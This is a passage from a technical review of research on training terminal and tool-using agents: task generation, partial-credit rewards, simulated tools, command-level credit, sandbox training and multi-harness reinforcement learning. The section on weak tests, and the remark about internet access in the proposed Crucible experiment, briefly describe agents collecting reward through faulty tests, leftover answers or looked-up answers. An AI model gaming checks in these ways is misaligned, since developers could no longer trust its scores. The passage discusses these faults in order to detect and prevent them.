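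Imitation can also make a stronger student worse. Ivison and colleagues assembled 327,299 trajectories, most of them from the February study's collection. Imitating them raised Qwen3-8B's score on Terminal-Bench Lite from 7.3 to 16.4 percent but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's from 41.9 to 31.3 percent. They attribute the drop to teachers that were too weak for the newer model, so they trained that model with reinforcement learning alone.

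#### Tasks of the right difficulty

Gemini 3 Flash solved 92 percent of a sample of tasks from Endless Terminals on the first attempt, and 49 percent of a sample from TMAX. As Qwen3.5-9B improved on Endless Terminals, the number of tasks it solved on every attempt in a group grew. By the end of training, most attempts had an advantage of zero, so the system had to generate seven times as many as a batch needed.

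Shen and colleagues adjust the difficulty to the model they are training. If it solves a task more than half of the time, a language model adds steps or special cases. If it solves the task less often, the language model changes the setting or the software involved, and if it never solves the task but passes some of the tests, the language model simplifies it. They also give partial credit. If an attempt passes p of n tests, the reward is

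r = p/n, plus 0.2 if p = n.

With partial credit, an attempt that passes three of eight tests earns 0.375 instead of 0. Partial credit raised the share of tasks with differing rewards across attempts from 49 to 86 percent.

Stronger models need harder tasks. TMAX training barely changed Qwen3.6-27B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which rose from 43.6 to 43.9 percent. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a larger training recipe with a stage that draws on Endless Terminals and SETA. Its model gained only 1.4 points in that stage, from 38.8 to 40.2 percent.

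Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, improved the same Qwen3.6-27B by 14.4 points. They collected 47,678 public terminal environments and kept only the 127 that passed strict checks of quality and difficulty. One check was that Claude Opus 5 solved the task in at most four of eight attempts. They added new tasks to reach 500, then repeatedly modified the tasks to require more steps, rarer skills or less familiar situations. Training began with the earliest versions and moved to later ones as the model mastered them. They also used a different harness and allowed four hours per task, so the harder tasks may not explain the whole difference from TMAX.

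#### Tests that accept incomplete work

The generators of Endless Terminals and SETA both check that the tests fail at the start and that some solution passes. A test for the log task that checks only whether `/app/result.txt` exists would meet both conditions, but the agent would get a reward for listing any five logs.

Such weak tests may be common. Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol examine the 14,601 tasks they first generated. It judged 76.4 percent to have tests that were too weak and found answers left in the container in another 10.9 percent. It found only 7.7 percent to be free of faults. People did not check these judgements, but the same model's repairs raised the trained model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite from 59.8 to 65.6 percent. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1, from 27.3 to 29.6 percent, is small enough to be due to chance.

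SETA guards against the opposite fault, tests that require something the instructions don't mention. When every attempt at a task fails, a language model reviews the records of those attempts and classifies the task as too hard or badly designed. It found 94 badly designed tasks.

### Training with simulated tools

Running thousands of containers is expensive. Ivison and colleagues estimate that the containers for one training run of their 9B model would cost about $3,150 on a commercial service. Predefined tools are easier to simulate than a full shell because each does only one thing.

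*ToolVerse* (2026) describes a method for building such tools. The method starts with lists of tool descriptions from Toucan, an open dataset of MCP tool use. For each list, it infers the kind of application the tools belong to, such as a shop or a ticket desk, and creates a small mock database of Python dictionaries. It then generates a Python function for every tool. A tool for cancelling orders, for example, would find an order in the database and change its status.

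*ToolSpace* (2026) connects tools according to records of real calls, so its tasks combine tools that people use together. In a check similar to those for terminal tasks, it keeps a task only if replaying the reference solution from the starting state satisfies every condition on the result.

*Agent-World* (2026) trains models with 8 and 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning in generated tool environments. Between training rounds, an automatic system diagnoses the models' weaknesses and creates tasks that target them. The trained models outperformed comparison models across 23 benchmarks of tool use, software engineering, research and reasoning, and performance rose with the number of environments. The software engineering results suggest that the benefits may extend beyond calling predefined tools, but they don't measure shell use separately.

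*Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on tools that do not appear in its function-calling tests, which include BFCL. It also tests whether training weakens the agents' programming, mathematics and instruction following. None of these tests requires a shell.

A better test would train one copy of a model on simulated tools and another on generated terminals, then compare them on Terminal-Bench. The software for this exists, since *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) uses the same framework, unmodified, to train both a bash-only agent that fixes bugs and agents that operate database-backed applications.

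Transfer may be limited. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), an agent had both a shell and dedicated tools, and reinforcement learning cut the share of shell calls from 22.6 to 13.9 percent. The model had learned to choose a suitable tool where one existed. In a terminal without such tools, it would have to write the operation itself.

### Is composition itself learned?

Training might teach a small model to combine operations as readily as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did on office tasks, but a pass-or-fail reward is a weak signal for learning this. If an attempt succeeds, a well-chosen pipeline gets the same advantage as any useless commands before it.

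#### Credit for individual commands

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, give each command its own advantage by comparing it with similar commands in other attempts. They parse a command into a syntax tree and convert the tree into a sequence of tokens, σ(a), which records loops and other control structures, program names and simplified arguments. The distance between commands a and b is

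d(a, b) = Lev(σ(a), σ(b)) / max(|σ(a)|, |σ(b)|),

where Lev is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other, and |σ(a)| is the length of σ(a). Leaving out arguments for simplicity, a pipeline of `find`, `sort` and `head` might become the four tokens (pipeline, find, sort, head). If another attempt uses `tail` instead of `head`, one token in four differs and the distance is 0.25. The distance to a single `cat` command is 1.

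The advantage of a command has three parts:

- The episode part subtracts the median reward of all attempts at the task from this attempt's reward and divides by their median absolute deviation, a measure of spread. It is the same for every command in an attempt.
- The turn part compares the attempt's reward with the average of other attempts that ran similar commands at the same turn.
- The tree part compares different kinds of command at the same point. If V(S) is the average reward of attempts with a similar history S, and V(K) the average of those that continued with a command of kind K, it uses V(K) − V(S), plus a discounted share of the same differences at later turns.

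The method scales the parts, adds them with weights and limits extreme values.

Suppose four attempts reach the same point. Two continue with a pipeline and both succeed. The other two open the files one at a time, and one succeeds. V(S) is 0.75, so at this turn the difference is +0.25 for the pipeline and −0.25 for opening files separately, even in the attempt that succeeded. The method treats each command as a unit, so it doesn't credit `sort` separately from `find`. GRPO would give the same advantage to all commands in the three successful attempts.

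Su and Wen trained Qwen3-14B and tested it on ShellOps, their own benchmark of file tasks. The trained model solved 21.9 percent of the tasks that required both an answer and file changes, compared with 7.2 percent before this training and 11.3 percent for the best competing method. A version with only the episode part solved 10.9 percent.

The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. On a harder set of 150 tasks with at most six steps, the method scored 22.9 percent and a competitor scored 27.1 percent. The method scored higher than the competitor, at 29.9 percent, only when the agent also received a selection of relevant files before its first command. The researchers report results with this aid only for their own method.

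The results also vary erratically with the number of consecutive commands the method compares. On tasks that ask for a text answer, the score was 34.7 percent with one command, 29.8 with up to two, 44.5 with up to three and 41.1 with up to four. The score with up to two is lower than the 39.0 percent without the method's turn and tree parts, so some of these differences may be random variation between training runs.

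#### What training changes in the commands

Counting the composed commands a model writes on the same tasks before and after training would directly measure whether it has learned to compose commands. No such count seems to have been published, and higher pass rates do not show that a model has learned to do this.

*CodeScout* (2026) comes closest. It trains models to find relevant code and, every ten training steps, records which command-line programs they use. The 14B model first used a mix of programs, including `grep`, `find`, `wc` and `cat`. After about 200 steps, it relied mostly on `sed` and the search program `rg`. These figures show that the model came to use fewer different programs, but not how many it joined in one command.

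Ivison and colleagues found that commands and reasoning both became longer over the first 150 training steps. A longer command may be a more elaborate pipeline, or it may just contain a longer file. In the trajectories that *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) analyses, 29.2 percent of the commands that act on the environment write a file with `cat`, and 18.3 percent run a script with `python3`.

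A drop in the number of steps can also have more than one explanation. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), training cut the median number of steps on one benchmark from 150 to 98. The model may have done more in each step or taken fewer mistaken steps.

*ProgAgent* (2026) shows that training makes programmatic tool calling more reliable. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3-14B's average reward rose from about 0.50 to 0.70 when it called tools through programs, and runtime errors fell from 6.4 to 3.6 per attempt. With direct tool calls, the reward rose only from 0.08 to 0.15. The programs also needed about half as many tool calls as direct calling, but this comparison between interfaces doesn't show that training made the model combine more operations.

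Terminal-Bench scores are especially poor evidence that a model can compose commands in the shell. Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026), in *unix-ctf*, point out that a model fluent in Python but weak in Unix can pass a substantial share of Terminal-Bench 2.0. They generate tasks that test Unix skill more directly, but each task uses a single Unix feature to hide a short code in a container, so the tasks mainly test knowledge of individual features.

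A model can also solve more tasks by reacting better to errors. In one SETA task, the agent had to configure a web server in a container that lacked `sudo` and the usual service manager. The trained model adapted its commands to each error message and passed all eight tests, while the untrained model passed one. The trained model could have adapted this way while running one simple command at a time.

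The TMAX models are public, so researchers could run the original and trained versions on the same tasks and count the operations in each command. They could also repeat the test in a harness that accepts only one program per action. If combining programs in one command contributes to the gain from training, the gain should be smaller in that harness.

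## Training in a general sandbox on ordinary questions

Every task in a generated terminal environment needs its own tests and often its own container, and many of the tests are faulty. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this work by training agents on ordinary reading questions, with the same container for every question. They also measure how much models without this training gain from the container on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents and instruction following. Models can attempt all of these without tools, so their scores without them are a natural baseline.

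### A nearly empty computer

The container runs Linux and has Python, a few scientific libraries and internet access. The agent has bash, a file editor and a command that ends the attempt. It can take up to 100 turns and has to write its answer to a file. Since the agent installs anything else it needs, one 1.1 GB image is enough for every task, whereas SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks for training, takes up 6 TB.

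In the baseline, the model answers in a single response. The container prompt also differs from the baseline prompt. It tells the model to write and run code, and forbids it to work out the answer by reasoning alone or to write a program that just prints a choice such as "A". It also encourages the model to install packages and try several approaches. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of a computer and strong instructions to use it.

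### Gains and losses without training

Cheng and colleagues published the first version of the paper in January 2026 as *LLM-in-Sandbox Elicits General Agentic Intelligence*, and some results changed when they revised it. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost with the container. It gives results from both versions for the two Qwen models, which the researchers also trained, and from only the first version for the other five.

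| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +6.4 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +5.2 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +4.0 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi K2 | +4.2 | −1.4 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
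| Qwen3-Coder-30B, first version | +24.2 | +11.1 | +5.6 | +1.4 | −3.3 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, revised | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, first version | −5.9 | −4.2 | −5.5 | +0.2 | −25.0 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, revised | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| *Number of questions* | *30* | *650* | *450* | *500* | *100* | *300* |

The revised paper's abstract reports substantial gains for strong models across all six areas, but its table shows losses in five of the 36 results for the six larger models. These include drops of 6.8 points for GPT-5 in biomedicine and 11.7 for MiniMax-M2 in instruction following. Several of the gains are too small to distinguish from chance. On the 450 chemistry questions, three models gained about one point or less, while the difference between two scores near 80 percent has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The first version's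 case studies also define strong models as those that do better with the container, so the claim that strong models benefit is partly true by definition.

The gains were clearest in mathematics, where all six larger models improved by at least four points. An agent can test a conjecture numerically or search through cases, and 43.4 percent of the strong models' turns on these problems contained such computation. But the results come from only 30 problems, all from one competition, which each model attempted 16 times.

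Biomedical questions require less computation. Strong models averaged only 6.5 turns per question, and they installed software or requested data from the web in 4.3 percent of turns, compared with 18.4 percent in chemistry. The prompt may also have hurt performance, since its instruction to derive every answer from code doesn't suit questions that mainly require medical knowledge. A run with the same container and a neutral prompt would test this.

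Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, lost 13.5 points in mathematics in the revised version. It averaged 23.7 turns, compared with 12.6 for the stronger models, but a much smaller share of its turns contained computation or work with files. Having only bash harmed a small Nemotron model in a similar way on software tasks.

Some of the differences between versions come from changes in the baseline, which is the score without the container. Qwen3-Coder solved about 42 percent of the mathematics problems with the container in both versions, but its baseline rose from 17.9 to 26.0 percent, which cut its gain from 24.2 points to 15.5. Qwen3-4B's loss of 25 points on long documents became a small gain mainly because its baseline fell from 30.8 to 8.6 percent. In physics, a larger language model judged the answers in the revised version and gave both Qwen models much lower scores.

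### Long documents and token use

The long-document questions come with about 100,000 tokens of text. In the container, these documents are files that the agent can search with `grep` instead of reading in full. Qwen3-Coder used 12,900 tokens per question this way, compared with 102,900 when it had no container and received the documents in its prompt.

Cheng and colleagues found that, across all six areas combined, the four models they measured used 16 to 51 percent fewer tokens with the container than without it. The entire reduction came from the long documents. Averaged over the other five areas, DeepSeek used about 2.4 times as many tokens with the container, and Qwen3-Coder used nearly six times as many.

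The researchers also tested agents that worked in the container but received the documents in the prompt. The seven models averaged 35.6 percent with this arrangement and 48.9 percent with the documents in files, which the researchers take as evidence for storing long texts as files. But Claude's scores suggest that moving the documents into files mostly undid harm that the container had caused. Claude scored 60.5 percent without a container, 11.9 percent with a container and the documents in its prompt, and 61.8 percent with a container and files. One possible cause of the harm is the limit of 131,072 tokens per attempt, since the documents would fill most of it before the agent did any work.

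### Installing a tool that nobody supplied

In one chemistry task, the agent had to predict the properties of compounds given only their names. The names describe the molecules' structures, but a program can't calculate with them directly, and the container had no chemistry software.

1. The agent first installed RDKit, a chemistry library for Python. The library failed to load because it conflicted with the installed version of NumPy.
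2. In its eighth turn, the agent installed Java, which it needed to run OPSIN, a program that converts systematic chemical names into structures.
3. It looked up the latest release of OPSIN on GitHub and installed the program.
4. In turn 18, it ran OPSIN on the list of names. The output was in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text, such as `CCO` for ethanol.

An agent with a suitable tool catalogue wouldn't need this installation. For example, *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a chemistry benchmark, includes a tool for resolving chemical names.

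Installing software or using the web didn't guarantee higher scores. Agents did so more often in chemistry than in any other area, but only MiniMax-M2 gained more than six points there.

### Reading questions with the text stored in files

For training, Cheng and colleagues use an existing collection of texts from encyclopedias, fiction, news, academic tests and other sources, with questions about them. They put the texts in the container's `documents` folder instead of in the prompt, where a conventional exercise would put them. The prompt gives the folder's location, and the model has to find the relevant passage before it can answer.

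To make this harder, the researchers split long texts into several files, such as one for each section of a research paper. If a text fills only one file, they add unrelated files as distractors. When a text has a series of questions, they include the earlier ones and their answers in the prompt as examples and ask the model a later one.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model gets no credit for searching well or using a particular command. The rule varies with the type of question:

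- For a question with one correct answer, the reward is 1 if the model gives it and 0 otherwise.
- If several options are correct, the reward is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of chosen options that are correct and R is the share of correct options that the model chose. If A and C are correct and the model chooses A and B, both shares are 1/2 and the reward is 0.5.
- For free text, the reward is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the answer shares with a reference answer, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent.

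A model that reaches the limit on turns or tokens without submitting an answer gets a reward of 0. These rules replace the custom tests that each terminal task requires, but ROUGE-L can give a low reward to a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference.

Cheng and colleagues trained both models using a variant of GRPO with eight attempts per question. Each step used eight questions, so Qwen3-4B made 9,600 attempts over 150 steps and Qwen3-Coder made 3,200 over 50. As a text-only control, they also trained each model on the same questions with the text in the prompt and no container, to measure how much of any gain comes from the questions themselves.

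### Gains by area and model

The table gives the revised scores, in percent, for models tested with the container:

| Test | Qwen3-4B: before | After container training | After text-only training | Qwen3-Coder: before | After container training | After text-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.5 | 53.3 | 33.1 | 41.5 | 42.7 | 40.9 |
| Physics | 25.6 | 30.3 | 26.0 | 28.9 | 29.3 | 29.5 |
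| Chemistry | 49.3 | 63.3 | 50.4 | 54.0 | 56.7 | 57.1 |
| Biomedicine | 9.4 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 18.2 | 17.6 | 15.6 |
| Long documents | 10.5 | 17.6 | 14.1 | 23.9 | 36.1 | 21.9 |
| Instructions | 29.0 | 38.7 | 34.0 | 40.3 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 11.2 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 47.6 |

Qwen3-4B improved in every area, and in mathematics and chemistry it improved far more than it did with text-only training. Much of its 20.8-point gain in mathematics offset the lower score it had in the container before training. The untrained model's best score on these problems was 46.0 percent, without a container, so the trained model's 53.3 percent is 7.3 points higher.

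Qwen3-Coder already used the container well and gained much less from the training. Its only large improvement was 12.2 points on long documents, the test that most resembles the training. It gained an average of 0.3 points across the other five non-coding areas.

#### Software engineering

Both models solved more SWE-bench tasks after this training, although it included no software repair. Qwen3-Coder gained 3.0 points after training with the container and 2.6 points after text-only training, a difference of two tasks in 500, so the container contributed little to the gain. Either gain could also be due to chance. General training at least didn't make the model worse at programming, which was the researchers' main concern in running this test.

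They also trained Qwen3-4B in the container on other material. The middle column below is the average of its scores with the container in the six non-coding areas:

| Training material for Qwen3-4B | Six areas | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 11.2% |
| Mathematics problems | 34.1% | 15.2% |
| Software tasks | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Reading questions, text in the prompt | 31.4% | 16.2% |
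| Reading questions, text in files | 36.1% | 12.8% |

Storing the texts in files gave the best average across the six areas but the smallest gain in software repair. Training in the container on mathematics problems, which need no files, came within two points of that average, so practice in exploring files can't be the only source of the improvement.

#### Fewer wasted turns

After training, Qwen3-4B took an average of 7.0 turns per task instead of 23.7. The share of its turns that contained computation rose from 2.9 to 7.2 percent, and the share with file operations rose from 2.9 to 7.3 percent. Cheng and colleagues describe this as greater use of the computer. However, multiplying the shares by the number of turns shows that the model computed something in roughly 0.7 turns per task before training and 0.5 afterwards. The model mainly learned to waste fewer turns, which is useful but doesn't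 show that it learned to do more with a shell.

### What remains without the container

The trained models also did slightly better when they answered in a single response with no container. These are average scores over the six non-coding areas:

| Model, tested without a container | Before training | After container training | After text-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.6% | 31.2% | 29.3% |
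| Qwen3-Coder | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.0% |

Qwen3-4B gained 1.5 points on average from training in the sandbox, and more than half of that came from mathematics, where its score rose from 46.0 to 51.0 percent. Text-only training didn't raise its average, so the sandbox seems to have helped this model. Qwen3-Coder gained as much from text-only training as from training in the sandbox.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models carried over habits from the container, where every action produces feedback. They counted phrases such as "let's verify" in the answers. Qwen3-4B used them 20.2 times per response before training and 36.9 times after. The count barely changed for Qwen3-Coder, from 0.77 to 0.88. The pattern fits the smaller model's scores, but a count of phrases can't establish that checking caused the gain.

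Research on models that crop and enlarge parts of images suggests caution in crediting tool use for improvements that remain without the tool. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained models with and without the cropping tool, then tested both without it. The two groups had nearly the same accuracy at each stage of training, so most of the improvement that remained without the tool came from reinforcement learning itself. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) likewise describes what models absorb from ordinary training with tools as incidental and unstable, and trains them directly to reproduce what a tool would have shown.

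Such gains don't require a general computer either. In *SciAgentGym*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate sequences of calls to scientific tools. The share of their science tasks it solved rose from 23.4 to 30.1 percent with the tools and from 18.4 to 23.3 percent without them. A 4-billion-parameter model improved by 5.5 percentage points with the tools but only 0.4 without them.

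### A computer or a good catalogue?

Cheng and colleagues compare models that have a computer with models that have no tools. Their results show that many models benefit from a computer on work unrelated to software, and that a weak model can learn to benefit. They don't show that a shell is better than predefined tools, because no agent in the experiment had a catalogue of such tools.

*SciAgentGym* and *Crucible* tested agents with scientific and general tools together, but not with the general tools alone. *SciAgentGym* offers 1,780 scientific tools, a database query and a function that runs Python. Averaged over the models tested, success was 4.9 points higher with this set than with no tools, but the effect ranged from +13.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to −0.6 for Pixtral-12B. *Crucible* gives agents 75 chemistry tools and five general ones, which run Python, handle files and resolve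 names. All 14 models did much better with the tools, and GLM-5.3, the best of them, rose from 0.239 to 0.545 on a scale from 0 to 1. In both benchmarks, the specialised tools may account for nearly all of the gain or for little of it.

The gains can't be compared across these papers because the tasks and models differ. The office experiment by Mak and colleagues did compare a catalogue with bash alone, but some of the gap it found came from things the catalogue couldn't do.

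*Crucible* would be a good place for a direct test, because specialists' software already stands behind its tools. The same models would attempt the same tasks in four conditions:

| Condition | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The chemistry tools, with nothing that runs code | How far a good catalogue goes by itself |
| A bare container with internet access | Whether agents can find and install what they need |
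| A container with the same chemistry programs installed | Whether a shell is a better way to use the same software |
| The chemistry tools and that container | Whether either adds anything to the other |

Each condition would need the same token budget and equally strong encouragement to use the tools provided. Internet access would need its own control, because the tasks come from published datasets and an agent might look up the answers. *Crucible* runs agents' code offline for this reason. An agent with access only to a mirror of software packages could install OPSIN but not look up the answers.

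Training needs a similar comparison. An agent could answer most of the reading questions without a shell, using functions that list, search and read files. Researchers could train one copy of Qwen3-4B with only those functions and another with bash, on the same questions, then test both in the container, with an unfamiliar catalogue, and without tools. If the first copy improved as much as the second, the benefit would come from having to look for information, and the choice of interface would matter little. If only the second improved in mathematics and chemistry, that would be evidence that practice with a general computer teaches something that practice with a few fixed tools does not.

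## Training through several harnesses

A model that practises in one harness may learn to solve tasks, or only to solve them in that harness. In *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the KwaiKAT team at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, claims that reinforcement learning in a single fixed harness often teaches a model that harness's conventions. This problem is called harness overfitting, and the team distinguishes three forms:

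- **Format.** The model gets used to one way of writing actions, and more of its actions become unreadable when the format changes.
- **Context.** The model relies on the order in which the harness arranges the history, and does worse with another layout.
- **Control flow.** The model relies on the harness to tell it when to reflect and when to stop, and plans poorly without these prompts.

In the log task, a model with a format problem might try to search the 40 required files but write a search call that the new harness can't parse.

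To address this, the team varied all three features during reinforcement learning. The harnesses differ in whether they take structured function calls, code blocks or tags, whether they keep the full history, cut it or summarise it, and whether they add explicit planning to a bare loop. The team used mini-SWE-agent because its trajectories are simple, and Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenHands because they resemble the products in which people use the model. It also rewrote tool names and output formats in its training data and added faults such as missing software and truncated output.

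The report doesn't show that this works. Its main tests use Claude Code, one of the training harnesses, in which KAT-Coder-V2.5 solved 65.2 percent of SWE-bench Pro. The report also doesn't compare the model with one trained on the same tasks in a single harness. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) makes the same claim about single-harness training but recommends against using commercial harnesses for reinforcement learning, because their safeguards and long instructions steer the model too much. It instead combines small, interchangeable modules into many minimal harnesses.

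### Rewards within and across harnesses

In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B through four harnesses and tested it in those four and one other. They also compared two ways of computing the group-relative advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than other attempts at the same task.

Let r be the reward of one attempt at task x in harness h, either 1 or 0. The attempt can be compared with others in the same harness or with attempts in all harnesses:

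A(within) = (r − μ(x, h)) / (σ(x, h) + ε)

A(across) = (r − μ(x)) / (σ(x) + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a model attempts the log task four times in harness A, which has a shell, and four times in harness B, which has only `list_files` and `search_file` and stops after 30 steps. All attempts in A succeed and all attempts in B fail. If advantages are computed within each harness, every reward equals its harness's mean (1 in A, 0 in B), so all eight advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from these rewards. If advantages are computed across both harnesses, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of about +1 and each failure about −1.

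Comparing attempts across harnesses provides a training signal from attempts that would otherwise give none. But if the attempts in B were correct searches that ran out of steps, training on this signal would make those searches less likely. The model can't choose its harness, so it gains nothing from learning that tasks are easier in A.

In the training data of Le and colleagues, 55.1 percent of trajectories had an advantage of zero when advantages were computed within each harness. None did when advantages were computed across harnesses, because the researchers had kept only tasks with both successes and failures overall. The advantages computed across harnesses also partly reflected which harness was used. A classifier given only a trajectory's advantage predicted its harness 4.5 percentage points more accurately than it did with shuffled labels. With advantages computed within harnesses,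 it did no better than with shuffled labels.

### Small gains from training

Both versions of the model started from the same checkpoint, which had already learned from successful trajectories in all four harnesses. They then trained on the same 5,543 recorded attempts at 183 tasks. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each solved:

| Harness | Before reinforcement learning | Rewards compared within harnesses | Rewards compared across harnesses |
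|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 1.97% | 1.66% | 2.70% |
| OpenHands | 8.53% | 10.24% | 10.34% |
| Qwen Code | 7.44% | 6.94% | 7.44% |
| SWE-agent | 4.85% | 5.86% | 5.35% |
| *Average of the four* | *5.70%* | *6.18%* | *6.46%* |
| Minimal harness, not used in training | 4.38% | 4.28% | 4.38% |

Scores in the training harnesses rose by an average of 0.48 points when rewards were compared within harnesses and 0.77 points when they were compared across harnesses. The 0.77-point gain may be due to chance, since its interval runs from −0.21 to +1.75 points after correction for multiple comparisons. More than half of that gain comes from OpenHands. Neither version improved measurably in the unseen harness.

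The choice of harness mattered much more than training did. Averaged over six versions of the model, the solve rate was 9.27 percent in OpenHands and 2.14 percent in Aider. Training also barely changed the model's mix of searching, editing, testing and other actions. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, that mix differed at least 59 times as much between harnesses as between the versions before and after training.

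These results are weak evidence against transfer. The model solved only 2 to 10 percent of tasks in any harness, so the 0.77-point gain is about one seventh of its starting score. The test in the unseen harness could reliably detect only gains of about 0.9 points or more, so the researchers would probably have missed the gain even if all of it had carried over.

Reinforcement learning normally collects new attempts as the model improves, but here the model learned from a fixed set. Replacing that set halfway through one additional run brought no significant benefit. Le and colleagues cite a larger gain from Polar, a training system in which reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's score by 22.6 points in Codex, but by only 0.6 in Qwen Code.

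Nor did the researchers train a model in only one harness, so their experiment can't show whether using four helped.

### One harness or eighteen

*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison. It divided a harness into five components: system prompt, tool interface, output format, history handling and workflow. With three versions of each, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. One version of the tool interface, for example, gives tools meaningless names and adds extra tools that do nothing.

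They trained on 18 of the 243, chosen so that every pair of versions from two different components appears equally often. Two components with three versions each have nine such pairs, so each pair appears twice. The control was a model trained for as many steps in the basic harness alone. Both learned from a collection of 13,500 office-style tasks, and the table gives average scores on three benchmarks of similar work:

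| Model and training | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, one harness | 31.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, 18 harnesses | 40.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 30.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, one harness | 39.1% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, 18 harnesses | 44.4% | 41.2% |

Training in one harness improved performance in others, and training in 18 improved it more. The gain in Claude Code is better evidence of transfer than the gain in the 18 test combinations, because those combinations consist of components that the model had seen separately in training. Varied training barely lowered performance in the basic harness, where the larger model scored 59.6 percent on one benchmark, compared with 59.8 percent after training in that harness alone.

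On the same benchmark, training on all 243 harnesses helped less than training on 18, and three well-chosen harnesses gave the smaller model about three quarters of the benefit of 18. Training in OpenClaw, a complex commercial-style harness, left the models four to five points behind in Claude Code, which supports the choice of small harnesses in *MiMo-V2.6*. *Harness-S* (2026) also reports gains that carry over to Claude Code and OpenClaw, although the model scores lower there than in its training harness.

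### Planning learned in Claude Code

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, suggest that planning is a large part of what models fail to transfer. Harnesses differ in whether they ask for a written plan, how they divide work into steps and when they move from exploring to editing. The researchers first ran models trained by imitation, and the models these were built from, on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses:

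| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, original | 29.0% | 8.0% | 18.4% | 23.2% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 37.6% | 8.4% | 44.2% |
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 26.4% | 35.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 15.6% | 26.2% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 25.2% | 14.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 20.4% | 35.8% | 46.0% |

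Each trained model's scores vary more across harnesses than its original's, which Thangarajah and colleagues take as a sign that training makes models dependent on a harness. Yet outside OpenHands, the trained models beat their originals in 11 of 12 cases. SWE-Lego, which was trained only in OpenHands, solved 37.6 percent in mini-SWE-agent, where its original solved 8.0 percent. Most of these models kept only part of their gain in a new harness. The exception is SWE-Lego in OpenCode, which couldn't read the format of most of the model's calls.

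To measure how much a plan helps in Claude Code, the researchers gave Qwen3-Coder-30B plans from other models. It solved 42.8 percent of tasks without a plan, 48.2 percent with its own and 57.8 percent with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They attribute the 15-point gain from Sonnet's plan solely to the plan's quality. But the planner could explore the code for up to 500 turns, so a strong planner may have found the bug and described the fix.

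They then trained the model to imitate 576 successful trajectories from Claude Code, each with a plan followed by its execution:

| Harness | Before training, no plan | Before, own plan | After training, no plan | After, own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.8% | 48.2% | 52.8% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.4% | 47.6% | 49.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% | 42.4% |

Thangarajah and colleagues report gains of 13.0, 3.4 and 7.0 points, but they compare the trained model with a plan to the original model without one. When both models write a plan, the gains are 7.6, 2.0 and 5.2 points. The 2.0-point gain, in OpenCode, is ten tasks out of 500 and could easily be chance.

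It is also unclear whether the model learned planning in particular, because any successful trajectories from a stronger model might have improved its repairs. A version trained only on the planning phases did just as well without a plan, at 53.8 percent, but those phases include a lot of searching through code. The researchers acknowledge that they would need a control trained only on execution.

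### A trillion-parameter model trained in a bash loop

Reinforcement learning in one harness also seems to have improved a much larger model's performance outside that harness. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* describes how the training-data supplier Surge AI trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,000 software tasks and 700 terminal tasks, using only a bash loop like mini-SWE-agent's as the harness.

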